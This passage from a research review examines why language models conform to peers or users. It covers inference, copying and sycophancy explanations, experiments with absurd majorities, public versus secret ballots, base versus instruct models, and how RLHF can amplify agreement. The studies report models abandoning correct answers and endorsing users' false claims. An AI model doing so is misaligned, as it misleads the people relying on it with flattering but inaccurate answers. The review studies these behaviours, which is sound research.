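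All three explanations predict that models will conform less when they reason first. Reasoning can make a model surer of its answer, and under both inference and sycophancy a surer model is harder to sway. Under copying, a chain of thought that mentions the correct answer gives the model more instances of it to copy. Lower conformity doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Qu and colleagues) found that reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

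Telling a model to reason can reduce conformity even when it writes no reasoning. One of Kumarappan and Mujoo's defensive prompts told the model to think step by step from its own knowledge and to disregard what other models had said. Yield fell from 75.75% to 44.25%, even though the measurement forced the model to give a letter immediately, before it could write any steps.

Batra and colleagues tested whether agents decide before or after writing their reasoning. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning and forced the agent to answer immediately. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes made in debate appeared even without the reasoning, compared with 22.3% of those made without peers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% in Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% in Gemma. Replacing Qwen's reasoning with neutral filler preserved the gap between debate and no peers,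 but replacing it with Qwen's reasoning about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6.

So about half or more of these changes happened when the agent read its peers' responses, and the reasoning that followed mostly justified them. This is compatible with the halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, because Batra and colleagues' figures cover only the answers that changed. They leave out any case where reasoning led an agent back to its original answer, so reasoning could prevent many switches even if it comes too late to prevent most of those that remain.

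### Controls for length and repetition

Kumarappan and Mujoo partly separated an argument's content from its length by padding a user's insistent claim until it was as long as the three peers' arguments together. Yield rose only from 44.0% to 45.5%. But the padding repeated "the answer is B, not A", so it named both letters equally often and did not add to B's lead under the copying rule. The control therefore shows that length alone had little effect, but it does not rule out an effect of repetition.

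A cleaner test would use arguments that never name their answer. For example, one of the 400 questions is about what Kant thought was good without qualification. A peer arguing for the wrong option, "happiness", could write that everyone seeks it for its own sake, without using the word or its letter. If the model still moved towards that option, it could not be copying the answer. The unlabelled perspectives come close to this because they lack the opening statement of the answer, but their arguments may still name it.

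Conversely, researchers could shuffle the words of an argument, which would keep its length and every mention of the answer but destroy its meaning. If the model is copying, its answers should shift as much as they do with the intact argument. If it is inferring, they should shift no more than they do with the bare answer. Since scrambled text looks like a technical fault, researchers could also use a fluent argument from another question, replacing the names of the options so that each answer appears as often as in the original argument.

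In a third control, a peer would state one answer and argue for another. Kumarappan and Mujoo created a similar mismatch by accident. When they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the strong arguments, it classified 16.6% as supporting the correct answer, even though the prompt introduced each one with the wrong letter. Yield with named peers was 85.2% on the 264 questions without a mismatch, which implies only about 57% on the other 136, where the stated letters and the consensus line were just as wrong. The tested model therefore seems to have responded to the content of the arguments. But the mismatches probably occurred most often where the correct answer was obvious, and the tested model would have been harder to mislead on those questions anyway. Assigning the mismatched arguments at random would remove that problem.

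## Making the majority's answer absurd

A model has some reason to doubt an answer backed by a weak argument, and it has some reason to doubt an absurd answer even when no argument is given. If six participants say that a 3 cm line is as long as a 10 cm one, a model that weighs evidence should keep its own answer and trust those participants less afterwards. A model that is sycophantic or copying should shift as far towards an absurd answer as towards a sensible one.

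### What an absurd answer does to trust

Suppose a question has two options and three peers all choose B. The model assigns a 95% probability to the peers being honest, in which case each is independently right 90% of the time, and a 5% probability to their playing a trick, in which case they all name the same randomly chosen option. Bayes' rule then gives these results.

| Probability of B before | Probability of B after | Probability that the peers are honest |
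|---|---|---|
| 10% (plausible) | 75% | 74% |
| 0.01% (absurd) | 0.3% | 4% |

The peers' answers multiply the odds of B by about 28 in both cases, but the model switches to B only when B was plausible to begin with. A model that treats the peers' answers as evidence would shift its log-odds less for an absurd answer only if it had some further belief, such as that people who play tricks prefer absurd answers.

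The loss of trust is a better test. Under inference, if the same three peers agree on the next question too, their answer should multiply the odds by about 5 after the plausible answer and by only 1.06 after the absurd one. The sycophancy and copying rules contain no term for trust, so they predict equal influence in both cases. Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest is Weng and colleagues' Doubt condition, which showed that peers' earlier mistakes count against them but did not vary how absurd those mistakes were.

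Suspicion also limits how much evidence a large group's agreement can provide. If there is a 5% chance of a trick, agreement among any number of peers can multiply the odds that their answer is right by at most 39, because a trick can make a hundred peers agree as easily as three.

### Ease, certainty and plausibility

Researchers may call an answer obvious because the question is easy, because the model is certain, or because the wrong answer is implausible. Ease is how often people or models in general get the question right. Certainty is how confident the particular model being tested is before it sees its peers' answers, and plausibility is the probability it assigns at that point to the wrong answer they will give.

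A model's confidence in the right answer can vary separately from how implausible it rates a particular wrong answer. It may give Canberra a very high probability of being the capital of Australia and still rate Sydney far more likely than Tokyo. It may also split its probability between two dates for a seventeenth-century treaty while giving almost none to 1995.

A model that gives A a probability of 60% and B 0.01% starts with log-odds of −8.7 for B against A. A model that gives A 90% and B 9% starts at −2.3. The first model is therefore much harder to move to B, even though it is less certain of A. Researchers can't tell from a model's accuracy or certainty alone how far it is from the answer its peers will propose.

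### Lines, colours and medical images

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on three visual tasks. Each task was to pick which of two lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers kept only images on which the model gave the right option a probability of 1 when the prompt included no other answers. They then added wrong answers from other participants and measured the probability the model gave the wrong option.

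In most models this probability kept rising as the group grew to ten, in some cases almost to 1. In a few large models it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people. When half of the participants answered correctly, the effect almost vanished, as all three explanations predict.

A probability near 1 for the wrong answer is hard to reconcile with careful inference. Suppose a model gives the right colour a probability of 99.5%, then gives a wrong one 99% after seeing its peers' answers. Those answers have multiplied the odds of the wrong colour by about 20,000. Ten independent peers who are each right 73% of the time would justify this shift, but only if the model put the chance of a trick below about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who heard ten people misname a plain colour would probably put it higher.

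Copying alone does not explain the conformity either, because Bellina and colleagues found that models conformed more when the same answers came from "scientists" or "judges" and less when they came from "kids" or "chatbots".

Bellina and colleagues also made the colours harder to tell apart in ten steps, with 50 images at each step. Qwen2.5-32B conformed more as the task got harder (rank correlation 0.97). In a regression across the models, difficulty had a clear effect on conformity, but the model's confidence had no significant effect (p = 0.46), so they conclude that confidence does not protect a model from conforming.

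Their measure of confidence is too weak to support this. They used the logit of the right option, the raw score that the network computes before converting scores to probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the difference between the two options' scores, so adding 5 to both scores would raise the measured confidence without changing the model's preference. Difficulty may be the better measure of certainty here, because a wrong colour that nearly matches the reference makes the question harder, the model less certain and the wrong answer more plausible.

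*A controlled trial examining Large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's conformity on easy perception and expert judgement. The model judged the similarity of circles, identified brain tumours and made psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. It did each task ten times alone, ten times after five peers gave wrong answers, and ten times after peers gave a mix of right and wrong answers.

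| Task | Correct alone | Correct after mixed peers | Correct after five wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Brain tumours | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Children's drawings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity grows with diagnostic uncertainty, but the results for circles and tumours after five wrong peers differ by a single trial. The difference between circles and drawings is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 in a Fisher exact test on these counts).

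However, the ranking by uncertainty describes the three fields, and GPT-4o's own results alone do not reflect it, because the model made no mistakes in any field. Ten correct answers are weak evidence of certainty, since a model with a 26% chance of error would produce them about one time in twenty. A drawing also allows several defensible interpretations, so the peers' answer may have been more plausible there.

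### Words that fit a sentence and words that don't

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* varied plausibility directly. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times. One sentence describes a café soup that looked plain but was "surprisingly ______". In a multiple-choice version, the models then chose between two words, first alone and then after up to ten participants had all named the word the model chose less often.

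| Word named by ten participants, against the model's favourite | Average increase in choosing it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had written in at least 5 of 100 trials | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, near in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, somewhat similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

For the soup, GPT-6 Sol favoured "delicious", and the far word was "disgusting". The group never persuaded it to choose that word.

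Inference could produce this table, but so could a fixed push towards whichever word the participants name. In another sentence, GPT-6 Sol had to choose between "anxiety" and "unease". It chose "unease" in none of 100 trials when answering alone, and in all 100 after five participants had named it. If the probability of "unease" rose from below 3% to above 97%, its log-odds rose by at least about 7. The same increase would raise the probability of a far word that started at 1 in 100,000 to only about 1%.

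The companies that sell these models do not release the full probabilities that would show the shifts in log-odds. The sentences also have no single correct answer. "Disgusting" is an odd word for the soup but not a false one, so the experiment tests resistance to an unlikely continuation more than resistance to a known falsehood.

### Switching after a hundred identical answers

Guo and colleagues' MUSE framework measures prior certainty by asking a model the same question many times. If p̂(a) is the share of samples in which the model chooses option a, its uncertainty about the question is the entropy

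H = −Σ p̂(a) log₂ p̂(a),

summed over the options. A hundred identical answers give 0 bits. A split of 99 to 1 gives 0.08, an even split between two options gives 1, and an even split among four gives 2.

The questions came from two collections of ten-option problems, one medical and one covering economics and business. Guo and colleagues cut each question's options to the correct answer and three random wrong ones. After the model had chosen, the user added another wrong answer, option E, and asked the model to choose between E and its first answer. The "switch rate" is the share of first answers, right or wrong, that the model gave up for E, so it differs from the harmful revision rate.

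The tests covered GPT-5.4 and six open models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, with 100 samples per question from the open models and 50 from GPT-5.4.

| Questions | Average switch rate, H = 0 | Average switch rate, H > 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
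| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In every set, models switched more often on average when they were uncertain, but the difference varied greatly. Llama 3.3 70B's switching rate on economics rose from 7.0% to 77.2%, while OLMo 3.1 32B's rate on business fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.6%.

Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they include uncertain cases, but excluding these often lowers the rate only slightly. Qwen2.5-32B switched on 52.3% of all diagnosis questions and on 48.9% of those with H = 0, so most of its switching would still count as "pure sycophancy" under their definition.

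A further test varied the plausibility of E. When E was the wrong answer that the model had picked most often among the original ten options, models generally switched more than they did with a random wrong answer, even at H = 0. When E was the wrong answer picked least often, they switched at H = 0 about as often as with a random one. So a model can be closer to switching on some questions with H = 0 than on others.

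The last test changed the source of the suggestion. The neutral prompt was a request to consider E, the assertive one had the user say that E was correct, and the authoritative one attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Switching generally increased in that order. In Mistral and Qwen, the more authoritative wording raised the switch rate only at H = 0. In GPT-5.4, it mattered only when the model was uncertain, which is how a careful reasoner would respond to an expert.

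Guo and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the user's expertise, but the physician and the economists are third parties, so the effect need not depend on the user's approval.

### Claims that a model can check

MUSE counts a consistently wrong answer as certain. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* whether the model could solve the problem. In their tests, a user pushed a wrong answer for three turns. They counted how often a model that had not given this answer at first endorsed it at the end. They tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

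The models endorsed the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough to refute the user's answer and 48.0% when a model had to combine 12 or 16 clues. The easy and hard questions came in pairs about the same puzzle, so the length and content of the clue list could not explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the hard puzzle questions by how often each model could solve them. They called a question solvable for a model if the model's initial answer was correct in at least 80% of its other conversations about that question, and unsolvable if it was correct in at most 20%. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about solvable questions and 35.5% of those about unsolvable ones. So most concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that had no correct answer to give up.

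Two models repeated the test with maximum reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5's rate on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 12.5% to zero. The share of these puzzles that Luna solved at the start rose from 24.4% to 98.1%.

These results fit inference well, since a model that can refute a claim has little reason to accept it. But they do not rule out sycophancy. The eight models endorsed a user's personal choice in 77.0% of conversations, and Luna still did so about 90% of the time with maximum reasoning. Endorsing a choice can be reasonable, because no fact contradicts it. If these endorsements are sycophantic, however, the same tendency may be present in the factual conversations but too weak to override an answer the model has checked. Varying how the user pushed gave little sign that social pressure mattered, since plain repetition produced 15.0% adoption overall,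 slightly more than emotional appeals or fallacies such as appeals to popularity.

### Advisers of known accuracy

Prior knowledge complicates all these experiments, because nobody knows exactly how much evidence a model has for its own answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong et al., 2025) removed most of this problem. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided invented medical, legal and investment cases with two equally likely outcomes. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the prompt gave the accuracy of the clue and of the advisers.

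Zhong and colleagues estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 means that the model updated as much as Bayes' rule requires.

| Case | Stated accuracy of clue and advisers | Weight of private clue | Weight of a human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The models gave the advisers too much weight only in the legal case, where the evidence was weakest. Zhong and colleagues call this a "normative-like" effect of high uncertainty. They leave open whether the effect comes from patterns in human text or from sycophancy.

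A simpler explanation is that the models did not fully use the stated accuracies. At these weights, they treated advisers described as 55%, 66.7% and 70% accurate as if the figures were about 58%, 61% and 65%. Pulling every figure towards the middle overweights weak advisers and underweights strong ones, even if the models are not seeking approval. The models also gave AI advisers almost exactly the same weight as human ones, which a habit of pleasing people would not produce. Each accuracy appeared in only one kind of case, so the legal setting may also have contributed.

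### From certainty to sycophancy

Calling a model sycophantic because it yielded despite being certain assumes that evidence could not have changed its answer and that approval-seeking is the only other explanation. Neither assumption is safe for the H = 0 cases in MUSE.

Identical samples do not prove certainty, and the 50 per question from GPT-5.4 are weaker evidence of certainty than the 100 from the open models. The format of the question also matters, because multiple-choice trials can miss an answer that the model already gives to an open question. In the sentence-completion study, GPT-6 Sol wrote "spectacular" in at least 5 of 100 open answers about the view from a summit. In the multiple-choice version, it never chose the word in 100 trials when answering alone, but chose it in 99 of 100 after two participants had named it.

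MUSE also appears not to measure uncertainty about option E. Guo and colleagues report a separate entropy distribution for each way of selecting the four starting options, which suggests that the samples came from the version without E. A model can choose the same answer from A to D every time and still be unsure whether E is better.

To control for this, researchers can include E among the options from the start and read its log-odds directly, averaging over several wordings and option orders. They can then compare questions that start at the same log-odds, with and without someone supporting E. With closed models, they can only draw more samples, and showing that E's probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a single E.

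Even a model that is certain of its answer may switch for reasons other than approval. The main MUSE prompt was only a request to consider E, with no claim that E was correct. Some of the switching may be a response to the request to reconsider, since such requests also overturned correct answers in Hu and Qu's experiments. In studies of peers, models may also copy the wrong answer, which may appear six or ten times. Even without a peer whose approval a model could seek, Hu and Qu's unsigned lines overturned more than half of the answers that models had held with over 99% probability.

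Copying, at least in its simple form, is less likely in MUSE because the final instruction repeated the model's original answer, which was already in the conversation, while the new answer appeared only once. A researcher could test for copying by mentioning E equally often in text that does not support it, such as a note that E was printed in green. Copying predicts that the model will move towards E as much after such a note as after an endorsement, while sycophancy and sound inference predict no movement towards E after the note.

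An absurd majority may also change how the model interprets the task. When several participants all call a short line long, the model may treat the prompt as a role-play of a psychology experiment, or as a request to continue the group's pattern. It would then give the wrong answer because it was trying to follow instructions.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with a version of Asch's line-judging task for models. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the tested model replied. The prompt presented the exercise either as an ordinary group task or as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in none of 120 trials with the first prompt and in 83.3% with the second. It sometimes stated the correct answer in its reply but then gave the group's answer instead. When Bose replaced the lines with strings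 of invented symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from 0% to 39.2%.

Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials in all of these conditions. Naming the experiment had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B only when the prompt also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. It then conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with invented symbols, which suggests that it was reproducing what it had learned in training about Asch's study.

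Bose's results show that models can act out the expected result when a prompt names the experiment. All three models ignored the majority when the experiment had no name, so the results don't show that models do this whenever a majority is absurd. A memory of Asch also doesn't explain the visual tasks well, since Qwen2.5-32B conformed almost equally on lines, colours and dots. A more likely reason the results differ is that Bose's models read the task as text, where a wrong length or symbol is easy to check.

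The experiment's name may also work as an instruction, because it contains the word "conformity". Bose proposes testing this with a prompt that falsely calls the same task a memory experiment. If the model still conforms, the word "conformity" is not necessary. If it stops conforming, the label was at least part of the cause.

A follow-up question whose answer depends on the lines' true lengths would also help. After the model names the wrong line, the researcher could remove the participants' answers and ask which line a carpenter should copy to replace the reference. A model that the group had persuaded should repeat the mistake, while one that was only playing along should name the right line. A sycophantic model might also name the right line once the group's answers are gone, so the researcher would need to use the false label as well.

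## Testing for approval-seeking

A peer's label, arguments and past mistakes all affect how much a model could learn from that peer, so tests that vary them can't easily separate sycophancy from inference. Two other tests aim at sycophancy itself. One keeps the evidence the same and changes who will see the model's answer. The other uses base models, which have not had the training on human approval that supposedly causes sycophancy.

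### Voting in public and in secret

Bito and colleagues had six models vote on a matter of taste. Each model played one of 20 participants in a meeting to choose whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a "current private preference" for one fruit, then listed the opinions of a few other participants, who all preferred the other fruit. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit. They ran each condition 120 times and averaged over prompts with the fruits swapped.

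The main comparison was between a named ballot, where the whole group could see each vote, and a secret one. The peers' opinions were identical in both versions and neither fruit was correct, so inference and copying predict the same rate of conformity in both. Sycophancy predicts more conformity on the named ballot, because peers can only approve of a vote they can see.

Two further comparisons added a consequence to the named ballot. One varied whether the vote would count in the model's performance review, and the other varied whether the peers were regular teammates or temporary collaborators. The last comparison, meant to produce informational influence, varied whether the peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting.

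| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Regular teammates | Better-informed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More conformity | More | More | More |
| GPT-4o-mini | More | More | More | More |
| Gemini 2.5 | More | More | More | More |
| GPT-5.1 | Hardly any change | More | More | More |
| Llama 3.1 70B | More | More | No clear change | More |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No change | No change | No change | No change |

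Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named, and five conformed more when the vote counted in a review. Five also conformed more to better-informed peers, so most of these models responded to both kinds of influence.

The named ballot is the cleanest of these tests because it differs from the secret one by a single sentence about who sees the vote. A performance review also implies that a vote can be good or bad, so a model might assume that there was a right choice and follow its peers because they seemed to know it. GPT-5.1 responded strongly to the review and hardly at all to naming. It may have followed its peers for this reason, or it may seek approval only when something depends on that approval. The comparison of teammates has a similar problem because the prompt described the regular teammates as people the model had worked with before and the temporary ones as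 strangers. Familiarity and group membership therefore changed along with the prospect of working together again.

Llama 3.1 70B's results show why the control sentence matters. The model already voted with its peers every time on a named ballot, so the review could not have raised its conformity. The difference must come from the control prompt, which stated that the vote "will not be used in your performance review" and apparently made the model more independent.

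The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent votes would. Five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so most runs of a prompt would have produced the same vote. The rates describe the models' behaviour in this scenario well, but they could differ for a vote on another subject.

Bito and colleagues also tested whether a speaker's popularity affected the models. When the prompt included past discussions in which the group had backed a certain speaker, four of the six models followed that speaker more than they followed a speaker with no such history. In three models, some of this influence carried over to a new speaker who wore the same colour of shirt, while one model showed the opposite effect. The other two never conformed in this test. Past support could be evidence of good judgement, but shirt colour could not, so the shirt result would be hard to explain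 as sound inference if it held up in more models.

### The assigned preference

The main objection to this experiment is that the models had no preference of their own to give up. The prompt assigned one, and the experiment didn't measure how strongly a model held it. A model that voted for the banana departed from one line of its instructions, which is different from abandoning an answer it had worked out itself.

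The scenario may also invite role-play. In fiction and accounts of psychology experiments, a person with a "private" preference often gives in when the vote is public. A model playing "agent_00" could predict that such a person would conform more when colleagues were watching, and vote accordingly, which would produce the same results as approval-seeking. In Bose's experiment, one model conformed only when the prompt named Asch's study, which shows that models can act out an expected result. Bito and colleagues named no study, but their prompt made the conflict between private opinion and public behaviour just as plain.

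A better test would start from an answer the model gave on its own and change only whether the other agents would receive its next answer. Another test would reverse what the group approves of. If the prompt said that the group admires members who vote independently, an approval-seeking model should conform less on a named ballot, whereas a model that reproduces the usual story about peer pressure should conform more. But a model good at role-play would also adjust to the group's values, so this test would detect only cruder role-play.

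The audience seems to affect a model's answers even when the model has no character to play. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages containing claims that called for correction or qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The increase fits sycophancy, because the user's own profile indicates what they would like to hear. But the profile may also make the user's claims look better founded, so inference could account for part of the increase.

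### Base and instruct models under the same pressure

If training on human approval causes conformity, a model should conform less before that training. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this prediction in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They presented the wrong answer as coming from named peers, as unlabelled perspectives followed by a statement that all agreed, or in the assistant role. Each comparison used only questions on which both versions of the model, answering alone, gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8.

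The base model yielded at least as often as the instruct model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Mistral, whose base version still yielded on 58% of questions with named peers and 96% in the assistant role. In Qwen2.5-7B, both versions yielded on 4.8% of questions with named peers, but the rate in the assistant role fell from 92.0% in the base model to 37.9% in the instruct model.

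Kumarappan and Mujoo also report results for each version on all the questions it answered confidently. These figures are less comparable, but they show how much the families differ.

| Family | Named peers, base → instruct | Unlabelled perspectives, base → instruct | Assistant role, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% → 75.8% | 90.6% → 81.0% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2% → 87.2% | 73.5% → 56.8% | 96.3% → 100% |
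| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% → 15.2% | 50.0% → 24.5% | 56.9% → 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8% → 8.3% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 92.1% → 43.2% |

On these unmatched questions, the base model yielded at least as often in only 8 of 12 comparisons, because Qwen's instruct version yielded slightly more often in two of them. Either way, models yield to a wrong consensus without any training on approval, as Zhu and colleagues had also found, so such training cannot be a necessary cause of yielding.

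It is less certain that the training reduces the pull of a wrong consensus. The two versions answered the same questions, but they may not have been equally sure of their answers. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of 85%, the instruct model gives it 99%, and both put the rest on the peers' answer. The base model then needs a shift of 1.7 in log-odds to switch, and the instruct model needs 4.6. Peers who shifted both models by 3 would change only the base model's answer, even though they influenced both equally. Reporting the shifts in log-odds would settle the question.

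The prompt format may also have affected the base models. Kumarappan and Mujoo put every prompt into the chat format, with markers for the user and assistant roles. A base model has had little or no training on what these markers mean, so it may not treat text in the assistant role as its own earlier reply. It may instead continue the prompt as a transcript in which the same answer keeps appearing, and complete the final line, "The correct answer is (", by copying that answer or by predicting that the next speaker will agree.

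Finally, the comparison combines the effects of training on instructions and on human preferences. Training on preferences is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a preference model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that RLHF partly protects Qwen, but the training on instructions could have caused the whole improvement.

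### The case against approval training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues give the best-known evidence that approval training encourages sycophancy. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five adjusted their responses to the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest fall in Llama 2.

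"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences reward sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

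Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. The responses selected this way were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated the user's mistake more often and gave more flattering feedback on work that the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, which the researchers attribute partly to its earlier training on text and instructions.

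Newer data suggest that people's preference for agreement is weak and depends on the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far responses agreed with the user in three preference datasets, including the one used in 2023. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, an open site where visitors vote on responses, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to collect diverse values.

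Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed the training signal directly by training copies of Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge that rewarded either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in the copies rewarded for the value and 36.9% in those rewarded for its opposite, and it was higher in the former for all 20 values. Training with a judge that emphasized neither produced 37.9%. The reward therefore affected agreement, but the effect was small even though the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage it.

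### The condition for RLHF to increase agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a precise condition under which training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt in which the user has a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. RLHF raises the probability of high-reward responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

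It follows that

odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × m₁ / m₀,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses that the model would have given before training, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. Agreement becomes more likely only if m₁ is greater than m₀. When training is weak, this means that agreeing responses must earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. When it is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough.

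Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. If every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0 and β is 1, training raises the odds of agreement from 1:4 to 2.7:4, a probability of 40%. If the two rewards were swapped, the same training would lower the probability to about 8%. A model that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 0.3% of the time after being rewarded for agreement. This is why Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that the effect almost disappears when the original model is confident.

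Taking logarithms turns the formula into the sycophancy rule, with λ = log(m₁/m₀). This λ includes only what RLHF adds, and the model may have had some tendency to agree before RLHF.

A preference model learns its rewards from people's choices. If it can fit those choices exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction if the average log-odds of people choosing it are positive. People can choose agreement most of the time and the average can still favor correction. For example, if they chose the agreeing response 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons and 2% of the time in a tenth, the strong preference for correction in the tenth would outweigh the slight preferences for agreement in the other nine. Some people may also choose a false answer because they share the user's mistake, not because they enjoy flattery.

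To find out how often agreeing with a mistaken user earns more reward than correcting them, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public preference models. Agreement earned a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the prompts where correction earned more, the same procedure made agreement less common. A model that had been through RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the version trained only on instructions.

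### How both findings can hold

Approval training can increase sycophancy even though base models yield as often as instruct models, because the two sets of studies use different baselines. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia compare models before and after RLHF, while Kumarappan and Mujoo compare a base model, trained only on text, with the finished instruct model. For example, training on instructions might lower the rate at which a model yields from 90% to 30%, and RLHF might then raise it to 40%. The first comparison would show that RLHF increased sycophancy, and the second would show that the instruct model yielded less often than the base model.

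The studies also test different kinds of pressure. The preference data come from conversations between one user and one assistant, so any learned reward for agreement should most affect how the model responds to the user's opinions. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruct models on claims attributed to other models or to unnamed perspectives, not to the user. A reward for pleasing users may have little effect on responses to such claims, and the instruct model could be harder to mislead because it knows the subject better or better understands what the chat roles mean.

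The formula does not always predict that training raises the odds of agreement, even with a mistaken user. Kumarappan and Mujoo selected factual questions that the models could answer confidently, and people who rate responses to such questions may usually prefer the correct one. Training would then lower the odds of agreement. The fall in Qwen's yield is compatible with the theory if Qwen's training rewarded correct answers on questions like these.

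A base model that yields to its peers may still be showing something like sycophancy, because it may have learned from its training text to imitate people who go along with others. RLHF could then strengthen or weaken the habit, depending on which responses it rewards more. Because base models yield without RLHF, approval training can't be the only source of agreement, but their yielding doesn't show whether a particular answer came from imitating agreeable people, copying the repeated letter or weighing the peers' claims.

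Testing the same model after each stage of training would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could present a wrong answer as the user's belief, as the view of several peers and as an unsigned line, and measure the change in log-odds each time. If RLHF creates a reward for pleasing the user, the change caused by the user's belief should grow most between the second stage and the third. Adding named and secret ballots would allow comparison with the test by Bito and colleagues, whose six models had all been trained as assistants. If a base model conformed more on the named ballot than on the secret one, it would have learned to do so from text about people rather than from rewards for agreeing.

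## Looking inside the model for copying

The tests described so far change the prompt or the training and compare the answers. With open models, researchers can also read and alter the internal states that lead to an answer. This is particularly useful for testing copying, because researchers already know of one component that copies, the induction head.

### How an induction head works

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. In the prompt "The answer is B. The answer is", the induction head attends from the final "is" to the token marked with "is", which is "B", and raises B's logit. None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for such heads using random tokens, where only an earlier occurrence can help to predict the next token.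 An induction head scores high on two measures. The prefix-matching score measures whether the head attends to the token that induction would predict next. To calculate it, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention weight the head gave to that token. The copying score measures whether the head then promotes the token it attends to. It compares the boost to that token's logit with the boost to all tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

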